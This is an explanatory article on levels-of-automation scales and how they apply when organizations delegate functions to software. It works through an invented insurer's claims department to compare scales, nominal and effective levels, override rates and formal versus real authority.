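# Levels-of-automation scales applied to delegation inside organizations

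## What automation scales measure, and what it means to delegate a function

A level-of-automation scale is an ordered list of ways to divide a piece of work between a person and a machine. It runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything with nobody checking it. The levels in between are mixtures, such as a machine that proposes an action and waits for someone to approve it. The best-known scale has ten levels and dates from 1978, when two engineers at MIT were studying remote-controlled arms for undersea work.

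Such scales come from human factors engineering, the discipline that fits machines to the abilities and limits of their users. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), Thomas Sheridan, one of the two MIT engineers, traces the field to the Second World War, when cockpits, gun sights and radios often had displays that operators could not read or controls that they could not reach. The field has usually studied an operator at a machine. Companies now hand over to software whole areas of work that dozens of people used to share, such as settling insurance claims or running a telephone network, and describe the result in terms of levels, though it is far from clear that these terms fit.

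### The basic terms

Automation means a machine doing all or part of something that a person did or could do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard, defines it more narrowly, as a device or system accomplishing by itself a function that a human formerly carried out. The broader meaning is more useful here because the middle levels of a scale mostly describe machines that only help a person, which the FAA's definition excludes.

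The other terms are easier to hold on to with a case, and an invented insurer will serve. It receives 500 claims a working day, 250 days a year, which makes 125,000 claims a year. Each claim takes 20 minutes by hand. A claims handler gives six productive hours a day and costs $300 a day. The staffing follows:

- 500 claims × 20 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of work a day
- 167 hours ÷ 6 hours per handler = 27.8, so the insurer needs 28 handlers
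- 28 handlers × $300 = $8,400 a day, which is $16.80 a claim and $2.1 million a year

A handler finishes 18 claims a day, so 28 handlers can finish 504, four more than the department receives.

A task is a bounded piece of work with a recognizable end, such as copying the figures from a repair bill into the file. A decision is a choice that commits the insurer to a course of action, such as paying the claim, paying part of it, refusing it or asking for more documents. A handler performs several tasks and makes several decisions in the 20 minutes spent on one claim. A function is a continuing area of an organization's work that contains many tasks and decisions. Claims handling is a function, and it continues after any particular claim closes. Somebody also has to change the rules when a new kind of policy goes on sale, answer complaints and notice when one garage's bills start to rise gradually.

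Delegation means giving another party the authority to decide or act on one's behalf while remaining answerable for the result. The insurer already delegates without automation when it lets a handler approve payments with the company's money. The handler's calculator is automation without delegation, because it does arithmetic but has no authority. When the insurer lets software approve payments, it automates the task and also delegates to the software authority that 28 people used to hold.

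### Being able, being allowed and being answerable

Saying that a machine "handles" claims conflates several things. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, by Beller, Flemisch and colleagues, distinguishes four: ability, authority, control and responsibility.

An insurer receives a claim for a dented car door, with a photograph. Software has the ability to handle the claim if it can estimate the repair cost as accurately as a human handler, and it has the authority if management permits it to pay on its own estimate. Control belongs to whoever can still change the outcome. A handler who may stop any payment, but sees payments only after the bank has sent the money, has authority over them but no control. Responsibility stays with whoever must answer for the result, and a policyholder who receives too little will complain to the insurer whether a person or software produced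 the figure.

Capability, authority, control and responsibility can be mismatched. Software may be able to do a task but have no authority to do it, which wastes money but hurts nobody. Software may also have authority beyond its ability, and then policyholders receive wrong payments. Or a handler may have to answer for payments that she had no means of stopping. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a 2024 conference paper on the design of such systems, treats consistency between the four as something that designers have to maintain.

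An automation scale covers only part of this. A rank shows how deciding and acting are split, and often whether the machine may act before a person approves. It doesn't show how well the machine does the work or who answers for it. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a paper by the human factors researcher Kaber that lists the failure to identify responsibility for system outcomes among the conceptual criticisms of levels. The insurer could therefore know the level of every decision in its claims department and still need another document to settle whose name goes on the reply to a complaint.

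### The lists of 1951

In 1950, before there were levels-of-automation scales, a working group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University set out to plan research for American air traffic control, and had to guess what part people would play in it. To help with this, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed what people did better and what machines did better. Engineers still call this the Fitts list.

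| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, from rules to cases, including computation |
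| Reasoning inductively, from cases to rules | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The group compared people with the machines of its own day and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Several entries in its list are now out of date, and critics have since found more fundamental faults. The list's two-column format matters for the history of the scales because it encourages readers to assign each piece of work to either people or machines, whichever does it better, and has no column for work that they share.

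Some of the insurer's work is easy to assign. Adding up a repair bill goes to the machine, and sensing that a claimant's story is inconsistent went to the person, at least in 1951. The decision to pay is harder to assign because it takes both deduction, to determine whether the policy terms cover the damage, and judgment, to decide whether the bill is plausible. Anyone who assigns the whole decision to one column will get part of it wrong.

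Fitts and colleagues were themselves less absolute than their list. The same chapter sketches four possible roles for people in a future control system:

1. none at all in operation, with control fully automatic
2. monitoring automatic equipment and taking over in an emergency
3. routinely performing certain critical functions while semi-automatic machinery does the bulk of the work
4. performing most of the critical tasks, with better displays, computers and communication links to help

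That is nearly a scale, although the group offered it only to illustrate the range of possibilities. The group also distrusted the second role, because people grow bored and inattentive on long, inactive watches, and a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. It concluded that machines should generally monitor people, though it presented the claim that people monitor badly as a hypothesis for further testing. The two columns became far better known than the range of possibilities or the concerns about monitoring.

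### Supervisory control

By the 1970s computers had made another arrangement practical, in which a person directs a machine that does most of the detailed work unaided. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, defines it strictly: one or more operators set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means sensing the effect of an action and correcting the next one, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating once the room is warm. A looser definition also includes computers that turn a person's general command into detailed actions without checking the result.

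The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary and learn from what happened. At the insurer, a claims manager might decide which sorts of claim the software may pay, enter the rules, watch the day's payments, suspend them when a hailstorm brings in claims that the rules did not cover, and rewrite the rules the following month. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost continuously while monitoring, gives new instructions after an intervention less often, and learns only slowly what to change in the plan.

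Sheridan and Hennessy explain that engineers took the term "supervisory control" from the way a supervisor deals with human staff, who receive general directives, turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. The more intelligent the staff, the less the supervisor needs to take part. Using this vocabulary to describe a claims department returns the metaphor to the office, but with part of its original meaning missing. The engineers kept the flow of instructions and summaries, but had no need to reproduce other things that make an employee a delegate, such as a duty to the employer or the standing to refuse an instruction.

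### Why the undersea engineers wanted steps in between

The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's studies of undersea supervisory control, according to a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on an undersea manipulator. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) came out of this work. It reviewed how people and computers could together control teleoperators, which are remotely operated vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms, to search the seabed and to recover and manipulate objects.

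Both simple solutions failed undersea. Sending divers deeper was expensive and dangerous. Murky water and poor communication hampered full remote control by hand, especially of vehicles without a cable, whose pictures reached the operator slowly, one frame at a time. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* tested a display that predicted the vehicle's movement. In simulation, it gave operators good control in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. Vehicles without a cable could follow simple pre-programmed paths or steer toward a target, but full automation was out of reach for many undersea jobs because they are different each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could work out such a job alone.

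The remaining option was to split a single task between the operator and the machine. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a laboratory system, SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. An example program from the same laboratory took a nut off a bolt. The operator moved the arm to the nut and pressed a button. The machine gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set level meant that the nut was still on the thread, so the machine let go, went back and turned again. When the resistance dropped, the machine returned control to the operator, who could also take control at any point by pulling on the control stick.

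The removal of the nut was neither simply automated nor simply manual, because the person chose the nut and could stop the work, while the machine determined when the nut was free. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the levels as a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. It adds that critics faulted the scale for not telling designers how to use it, and that the original report was never intended to do so. The scale was a vocabulary for describing arrangements. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) were more ambitious in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also cautioned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which makes it hard to read a level as simply the amount of work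 removed.

### From one operator to a department

The research behind the scales has rarely looked beyond a single operator. Palanque writes in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* that work on human-automation teams has mainly considered one automation interacting with one operator, while a separate field has spent decades studying how groups of people collaborate through computers. Sheridan divides the development of supervisory control into six stages, and even in the sixth, a single person is in charge of several processes.

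Two of the older works discuss organizations. Fitts and colleagues considered the division of work among people separately from the division between people and machines, and found very little research on it. They relied instead on two rules that would suit any office: leave each decision to the person with the best information, close to where that information arises, and spread the load fairly. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured, without data, that the more layers an instruction passes through, the more likely a bad one is to cause a loss of control, unless subordinates interpret it according to local conditions. A fixed payment rule does not interpret instructions this way, as human handlers routinely do when they receive a clumsy directive.

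A level of automation records how much of a decision a machine takes from a person. If the insurer gives each of its 28 handlers a program that recommends a settlement, which the handler accepts or changes, a level describes each pair of handler and program well enough. But suppose the insurer delegates claims handling as a whole, so that one program pays the simple claims, another looks for fraud, a few handlers take the remaining claims, and a manager sets the rules for all of them. No single person can then serve as the baseline. The handlers who left no longer make any of the decisions, those who stayed may be deciding harder cases than before, and the manager now settles by rule thousands of claims that she never used to see. The department's level might be that of its most common decision, that of its most expensive one, or an average across them all, and the three could easily differ.

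## Placing a single decision on the ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank drew up their 1978 scale for one small step of choosing and acting, so applying it at the insurer has to start with one decision on one claim. For the dented car door, with a repair bill of $900, the handler can pay the bill, pay part of it, refuse it or ask for more documents.

Most writers quote the scale in the shortened version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The second column below gives that wording, as reprinted in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019). The other columns apply the scale to the car door.

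| Level | Wording of 2000 | What happens to the claim | The handler's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions | The handler reads the bill and the policy, decides and sends the money | Does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | The program lists all four choices | Picks from the full list and carries out the choice |
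| 3 | The computer narrows the selection down to a few | The program lists two: pay in full or ask for documents | Picks from a short list and carries out the choice |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative | The program suggests paying $900 | Follows the suggestion or not, and makes any payment |
| 5 | The computer executes that suggestion if the human approves | The program pays $900 once the handler clicks "approve" | Must approve first |
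| 6 | The computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | At noon the program announces a payment of $900 for 4 p.m., and at 4 p.m. it pays | Has a limited time to veto |
| 7 | The computer executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The program pays $900 and sends the handler a notice | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | The computer informs the human only if asked | The program pays $900, and the handler finds out only by looking up the claim | Learns of it only on request |
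| 9 | The computer informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | The program pays $900 and sends a notice only if it rates the payment as worth one | Learns of it if the program so chooses |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The program pays $900, sends no notice and accepts no instruction | None |

The wording for levels 8 and 9 mentions only informing the human, so the reader has to carry over from level 7 that the computer has already acted.

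For a firm, the most important line runs between levels 5 and 6. An easy way to find it is to ask what happens if the handler goes home at noon without taking any action. The garage still gets its money that day at level 6 or above, but not at level 5 or below.

A decision with a time limit belongs at level 6 only if the action goes ahead when the person does not respond. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software that analyses data jointly with its user, describes a program for sorting documents into topics. The program proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks "accept". On that description, it belongs at level 5 because it needs the user's approval.

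Level 9 is easy to assign by mistake. It requires the program to estimate for itself which payments a handler would want to know about. If the insurer's managers write a rule that the program must report every payment above $5,000, the managers have decided what to report, and the arrangement is level 7 for payments above $5,000 and level 8 for those below it.

Few systems use the whole range. The review of visual analytics found only five of the ten levels in that field, and at the highest of these the system acts first and then informs the user. It also found one system that worked at two levels, because its main part offered several options while a simpler module recommended one. That a product can have more than one level is a good reason to rate individual decisions rather than the whole product. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, uses the scale to compare air traffic control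 with the cockpit. It reports that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were starting to appear on controllers' screens years after pilots had acquired autopilots and flight management systems.

Some arrangements fall between two levels. A writer at SmartData Collective, a site about business data, applied the scale to commercial decision systems and found that it lacked a level between 1 and 2 for a program that gathers the information a person needs but offers no choices. At the insurer, this would be a screen showing the photograph, the bill and the policy terms side by side. Such a screen may save the handler half her time, yet level 1 is still its closest match. The gap exists because the 2000 table covers only the selection of decisions and actions.

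Other researchers have managed with fewer rungs. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris from 1995:

1. the person decides and acts alone
2. the system suggests
3. the system decides and acts with the person's agreement
4. the system decides and acts unless the person vetoes
5. the system does everything

Approval and veto each keep their own level, while the ways of offering choices share one level and the ways of reporting afterwards share another. A firm that finds ten levels too many for its records could reasonably use this grouping.

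### What the short version left out

The 1978 table had three columns. One described each arrangement in words, and the other two listed the human's and the computer's functions using the verbs request, get, select, approve, start and tell. Arrows between the columns showed the order of events. At level 5, the program gets the options for the car door and selects one. An arrow leads to the handler, who approves the choice, and another leads back to the program, which starts the payment.

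The version of 2000 has only the descriptions, with different wording, and some of the changes matter to a claims department.

In the 1978 wording of level 1, the person does all the work up to the point of handing the decision over, and the computer carries it out, as *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* also explains. This wording still appears on practitioners' sites such as Designing Buildings, a construction wiki, and PetroWiki, a wiki for petroleum engineers. If a claims handler decides a claim without help and presses "pay", and a computer then transfers the money, the decision is at level 1 in the 1978 wording. It fits no level in the 2000 wording, where the human takes all the actions at level 1 and the computer offers choices at level 2. In most offices that call themselves manual, a person probably makes the decision alone and a computer carries it out.

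The short version also dropped the human's request for options, which PetroWiki's revised list includes at level 2. It therefore doesn't distinguish a program that a handler consults when she is stuck from one that shows her options before she has read the file. Both are level 2, but with the second program she may never form a view of her own.

At level 6, the computer in the 1978 table informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, while in the 2000 version the person has only a restricted time to stop it. A four-hour window for the car door would fit both versions, but a 30-second window would fit only the later one. At level 10, the computer in the 1978 table also decides whether to do the job at all. At the insurer, such a program could open or drop a claim by itself.

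A rating therefore needs a note of which version the rater used.

### Ranks, not amounts

The numbers on the scale only rank the levels. Level 8 is more automated than level 4, but not twice as automated, and nobody has shown that the steps between levels are equal in size. Moving from level 2 to 3 shortens a list of options, whereas moving from level 5 to 6 allows the program to spend money while the handler is away.

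Averages of levels are therefore meaningless. Suppose department A makes two kinds of decision, both at level 5, and department B makes one kind at level 2 and the other at level 7. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so A seems more automated. Now renumber levels 7 to 10 as 17 to 20. This preserves the order of the levels, which is all the scale provides, but B's average rises to 9.5 while A's stays at 5, so B now seems more automated. Renumbering does not change counts, such as how many of a department's kinds of decision take effect without approval, which is none in A and one of the two in B.

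The levels are ordered by several different criteria. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many choices the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in whether the person must act to approve the decision or to stop it, and levels 7 to 10 mainly in whether the person is told about it. The writer at SmartData Collective objected that the scale ties automation too closely to the number of options. Ben Shneiderman objects more broadly in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calling the scale "mind-limiting" because on its single dimension more automation always means less human control. He wants designers to rate the two separately and aim for high levels of both.

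The car door example partly supports him. If the garage has agreed to refund any payment that the insurer reverses within a month, a handler at level 7 has more control over the money than a handler at level 6 who has ten minutes to veto. The rank is still useful for showing who has to act and when, but it is a poor measure of how much anyone can still change.

### The level on paper and the level in the records

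A written policy gives the nominal level of a decision. Records of actual decisions show the effective level, which can change even when the policy does not. A paper on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society lists, among new activities for its profession, monitoring what people actually do all day, as opposed to what they say they do. It adds that this monitoring must preserve anonymity or be ethically defensible in some other way, a condition an insurer should consider before ranking its handlers by name.

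To find the effective level, the insurer needs five timestamps for each claim: when the program produced its recommendation, when a person opened the file, when somebody approved or changed the outcome, when the payment was sent, and when a person opened any notice. It also needs both the recommended amount and the final amount. Many systems overwrite the recommended amount with the final one, and then nobody can reconstruct what the handler did.

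| Policy | What the records show | Effective level |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5: a handler approves each payment | Handlers approve payments 60 at a time without opening the files | About 6 |
| Level 6: a handler has two hours to veto | The two hours begin at 6 p.m., when the office is empty | 7, if a notice is waiting in the morning |
| Level 7: a handler receives a notice | The notices go to a mailbox that nobody opens | 8 |
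| Level 5: a handler approves each payment | Handlers work out their own figure first and then type it over the program's | 1, in the wording of 1978 |

Classifying the first row takes some judgment. The handler approves 60 claims with one click, so each payment goes ahead unless she picks it out of the batch, as at level 6. The policy still appears to be followed because formally nothing happens without her click.

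The effective level of a decision often varies from case to case. Suppose the insurer puts the payment decision at level 5, keeps all 28 handlers and examines 10,000 claims from 20 working days. The handlers opened the file for 4,000 claims and approved the other 6,000 in batches. The accurate entry is then 40 percent at level 5 and 60 percent at about level 6.

### What an override rate can mean

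Managers usually want to know next how often approvers change the outcome. This override rate is the share of recommendations they received that they changed or refused. Corrections of a misspelled name don't count. If approvers changed 200 outcomes out of 10,000, the rate is 2 percent.

A rate of 2 percent looks like good news about the program, but the figure is a product of two others. Leaving aside cases where a handler spoils a correct recommendation:

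override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that approvers catch

Two very different departments can both arrive at 2 percent:

| | Good program, careful approvers | Poor program, careless approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 2,000 |
| Wrong ones that handlers changed | 200 (80 percent) | 200 (10 percent) |
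| Wrong ones that went through | 50 | 1,800 |
| Override rate | 2 percent | 2 percent |

We can't tell from the 6,000 unopened files which department this is. The handlers may have skipped them out of boredom, or they may have learned to recognize the doubtful claims from a summary line and opened exactly those.

The insurer can tell the two cases apart by checking claims that went through unchanged. It could draw 300 of those 9,800 at random and give them to handlers who cannot see the recommendation. About two of the 300 should turn out wrong if the program is good and the approvers are careful, compared with about 55 in the other case. At 20 minutes per claim, the check takes 100 hours, or roughly 17 handler-days, and costs $5,000. Two honest handlers will sometimes disagree about the same claim, so the insurer has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error. It can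 also plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the approvers catch.

Comparing handlers takes less work but is less conclusive. Each of the 28 handlers sees about 357 claims in the period. If every claim had the same 2 percent chance of a change, the probability that a handler would change none of them would be about 0.0007 (0.98^357). A handler who changes none either gets unusually easy claims or isn't reading them. A high rate is ambiguous too, because a handler who distrusts the program may habitually change sound recommendations by a few dollars.

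### Formal and real authority

The same problem arises in firms without decision software. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who lacks information may sign whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, in which case the boss has formal authority but the subordinate has real authority.

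Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. Each can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. Some projects are disastrous, so nobody picks one blindly. The boss becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. When the boss has formal authority there are three outcomes:

- With probability E, the boss is informed and picks her own favourite.
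- With probability (1 − E) × e, only the subordinate is informed, and the boss accepts the proposal.
- With probability (1 − E) × (1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

A claims program has a recommendation for nearly every claim, so e is close to 1 and the program's share of real authority is about 1 − E. If handlers open 40 percent of the files, E is at most about 0.4, and the program has real authority over at least 60 percent of payments it has no formal right to make. Formal authority corresponds to the nominal level, and real authority to the effective level.

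The model also gives a reason why E should fall as programs improve. Let B be what the boss gains from her favourite project and αB what she gains from the subordinate's favourite, with α between 0 and 1. Finding out for herself raises her expected gain by B × (1 − eα), before subtracting the cost of her effort. Aghion and Tirole used α for how far the two parties' interests agree, but it can equally represent the accuracy of a program. Suppose e is 1 and errors in the recommendations cost the insurer 2 percent of the amount at stake, so α is 0.98. A full check of the $900 car door then saves $18 on average, and the handler's time costs $16.80. On a $300 claim, the check saves only $6 at the same cost. An approver who skims small claims may therefore be acting in the insurer's financial interest, and if so, a policy of checking every claim carefully requires time that the insurer has not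 paid for.

Aghion and Tirole also found that the more a boss informs herself, the more often she overrules her subordinate, which discourages the subordinate from gathering information. This part of the argument transfers less well to programs, because a handler's overruling a program doesn't reduce its effort to gather information.

Formal authority also includes the right to change the level, which the ten levels leave out. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) treats the authority to allocate work between person and machine as separate from the level itself. At the insurer, the handler who approves the car door at level 5 usually cannot stop her manager from moving such claims to level 7 next month.

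### Managers' own scales

Managers had scales for sharing out decisions before engineers did. The best known has seven positions and comes from *How to Choose a Leadership Pattern*, which Robert Tannenbaum and Warren Schmidt published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958. At one end, the manager makes a decision and announces it. In the middle positions, she persuades her staff to accept the decision, invites questions, offers a tentative decision that they may change, or presents the problem and collects suggestions before deciding. In the last two, she sets limits and asks the group to decide, or lets the group act freely within limits that her own superior has set.

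This scale measures the trade-off between a manager's use of authority and a group's freedom. It covers discussion before a decision and includes little about what happens afterwards. An engineer's level 7 and level 8 would have the same position on it, because in both the subordinate decides within limits and only the reporting differs.

*Management Time: Who's Got the Monkey?*, which William Oncken and Donald Wass published in the same magazine in 1974, comes much closer to the ten levels. The monkey is the next move on a problem, and the article is about managers who let subordinates hand it back to them. Oncken and Wass ranked the initiative that a subordinate can take:

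1. wait for instructions
2. ask what to do
3. recommend, then act on the answer
4. act, but report at once
5. act, and report routinely

Recommending an action and then acting on the answer is level 5 on the engineers' scale. Acting and reporting immediately is level 7, as is acting and reporting later as a matter of routine. Waiting for instructions resembles level 1 as worded in 1978, in which the computer carries out what the person has decided. Oncken and Wass told managers to forbid the two lowest degrees of initiative, so that every subordinate who brought a problem also brought a recommendation.

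Their scale measures the subordinate's initiative, and it assumes someone who can notice that a problem exists. The engineers' scale measures how far the machine has taken over a step that somebody has already defined. A program at level 7 pays the car door claim without help, but it may never report that the same garage has submitted 40 claims for dented doors since March. A handler at the third degree would have brought that pattern to her manager with a suggestion.

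Oncken and Wass's scale also ends earlier, at routine reporting. It has no degree at which the subordinate reports only when asked (level 8) or only when he sees fit (level 9). An insurer that runs payments at either level gives a program latitude that Oncken and Wass did not offer any employee.

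## Splitting a function into information, analysis, decision and action

The ten-level scale has no rank for a program that only gathers information, however much of a handler's time it saves. Parasuraman and colleagues offered a way around this problem in the same paper that shortened the ten levels. They rated the machine's share of the work four times instead of once. They started from a simple account of how a person handles information (sensing it, making sense of it, deciding and responding) and matched a class of machine function to each step:

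- Information acquisition is sensing and recording data.
- Information analysis is drawing conclusions from the data, for example by combining several figures into one or predicting what comes next.
- Decision selection is choosing among alternatives.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

These functions are much smaller than a function such as claims handling. Many researchers call them stages, which avoids confusing the two. The table applies them to the claim for the car door.

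| Stage | Low automation | High automation | The insurer's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The program sorts the documents that a handler has requested | The program fetches all the documents itself | High: the bill, photograph and policy arrive without a request |
| Information analysis | The program adds up the bill | The program works out whether the policy covers the damage | High: the file opens with a finding that the policy covers the dent |
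| Decision selection | The program lists the possible choices | The program settles the amount | Level 4: the program recommends $900 |
| Action implementation | The program fills in the payment form | The program sends the money | Manual: a handler releases the payment |

The result is a profile of four ratings, in this case high, high, level 4 and manual. The ratings can vary almost independently. For example, a hospital computer might diagnose a patient by itself and leave the treatment to the physician, or the physician might make the diagnosis and the computer might then choose the treatment automatically.

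A profile can also show that a program has taken over most of the labor in a function while people have kept the authority. Suppose the 20 minutes for a claim are made up of 8 for collecting documents, 6 for checking coverage, 4 for settling the amount and 2 for paying. The insurer's program takes over the first two steps, which leaves 6 minutes. At 500 claims a day that is 50 hours of work, enough for nine handlers instead of 28, if nobody spends time checking what the program found. People still make every decision to pay, but each handler now makes about 56 a day instead of 18 and relies on facts the program gathered.

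The ten levels fit mainly the third stage, decision. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that the scale covers a system's outputs, deciding and acting, and leaves out its inputs, gathering and analyzing information. Most of the scale's wording makes little sense for inputs. For example, it is not useful to give a handler two hours to veto a finding that the policy covers dents, because the finding changes nothing until somebody acts on it. For the first two stages, it is more informative to ask how much the machine does to the data before a person sees it.

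Even at the decision stage, the levels fit only loosely. The handler makes the choice at both level 4 and level 5. The two levels differ only in who sends the money, which belongs to the action stage.

### Highlighting and filtering

Within information acquisition, Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished highlighting, which marks some of the information as important but leaves the rest in view, from filtering, which shows only selected information. They expected the two to affect people's performance differently.

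Suppose the car door claim comes with 12 documents, one of them an email in which the policyholder mentions that the door already had a dent. A program that highlights might mark the bill and the photograph and leave the email unmarked. The handler could still find the email if something about the photograph bothered her. A program that filters would show her only the bill and the photograph, and she would have no reason to think anything was missing. If filtering hides an important document in one claim in a hundred, the insurer decides five claims a day on incomplete files.

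None of the later safeguards is likely to catch these five. The coverage finding and the handler's approval are both based on the same reduced file. Her override rate will look normal because the recommendation is consistent with everything she can see. When the insurer samples approved claims for a second opinion, it should therefore give the second handler the unfiltered file.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that in research teams that include AI systems, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without the right to give final approval. Likewise, a filter at the information stage can influence the payment more than its place in the profile suggests.

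### A rival division of the work

A year earlier, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had divided the work differently in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Their four functions are monitoring (scanning displays to see the system's state), generating (drawing up options or strategies), selecting (deciding on one) and implementing (carrying it out). They assigned each function to the human, the computer or both, and named ten of the combinations.

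| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
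| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This taxonomy has a separate category for drawing up options, which the four-function model lacks, but it has none for analysis. At the insurer, checking coverage is six minutes of skilled analysis, so it deserves its own rating. Drawing up the options matters too, because a program that offers only "pay in full" and "ask for documents" has already ruled out paying part of the bill.

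Three possible values for each of four functions give 81 combinations, and the taxonomy names ten. The insurer's arrangement is not among them. Its program generates the option and a person selects it and carries it out, but the only named level at which a person alone implements is manual control. If the program sent the money after the handler's approval, the arrangement would come closest to level 7 in this taxonomy but would be level 5 on the ten-level scale. A vendor's claim of "level 7" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor names the scale.

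Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels on 30 people. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The participants, all university students, watched colored boxes of different sizes move at different speeds toward the center of a screen, and had to eliminate them before they arrived. They received rewards for boxes they eliminated and penalties for boxes they missed, with no credit for partial eliminations. Nobody could eliminate every box, so each student needed a strategy.

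Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student worked by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan, as at levels 2 and 3. This advantage held only while the automation worked. When it failed, students recovered less well if the computer had taken over implementation from them. They also performed significantly worse when they and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

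That last finding depends partly on the measure. Students dealt with fewer boxes at the levels with joint planning (4, 5, 6 and 8) than at levels 2 and 3. But they let the fewest boxes slip past at levels 7 and 8, and level 8 uses joint planning. Kaber and Endsley suggested that the planning role may have overloaded the students, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because students at levels 2 and 3 did all the planning themselves and dealt with more boxes. Comparing the computer's options with their own was probably extra work.

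Who generated the options and who carried them out affected performance, but who made the selection had no significant effect. This is a problem for the ten-level scale, which is mostly about selection. Redesigning a claims department because of this result would still be rash, since the students had seconds for each box while a handler has minutes for each claim, and an option the handler would not have thought of may be worth the time it takes to consider. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

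### When one profile is more automated than another

A profile of four ratings is more accurate than a single number but harder to compare. Researchers who wanted to pool experiments on different systems, to see what more automation does to performance, had to decide first which of two systems was the more automated. They adopted three postulates, each on the condition that everything else is equal:

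1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. Automation of a later stage is more automation.
3. A combination of higher levels and more automated stages is therefore also more automation.

The result is a ranking called the degree of automation. Four designs for the insurer show how far it reaches.

| Design | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case file: the program collects the documents and checks coverage | High | High | Manual | Manual |
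| Price table: the handler does both, and the program suggests an amount | Manual | Manual | Low | Manual |
| The insurer's present arrangement | High | High | Low | Manual |
| One-click payment: the same, but the program pays on approval | High | High | Low | High |

One-click payment is more automated than the present arrangement, because it has more automation at the last stage and the same amount at the others. The present arrangement is more automated than either the case file or the price table. The case file and the price table cannot be ranked against each other, because the case file has more automation in the early stages while the price table has a little in the late ones. Ranking them would require knowing how many steps of analysis are worth one step of decision, and no one has measured the stages in a common unit.

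Such conflicts are common. With three possible levels at each of four stages, there are 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs of different profiles. One profile is at least as high as the other at every stage in only 1,215 of those pairs, or 37.5 percent. (For two profiles A and B, each stage allows six ways for B to be equal to or higher than A, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296, minus the 81 cases in which the profiles are identical.) The second postulate settles some of the remaining pairs, such as a program that only sorts documents against one that only suggests amounts, but leaves many unsettled.

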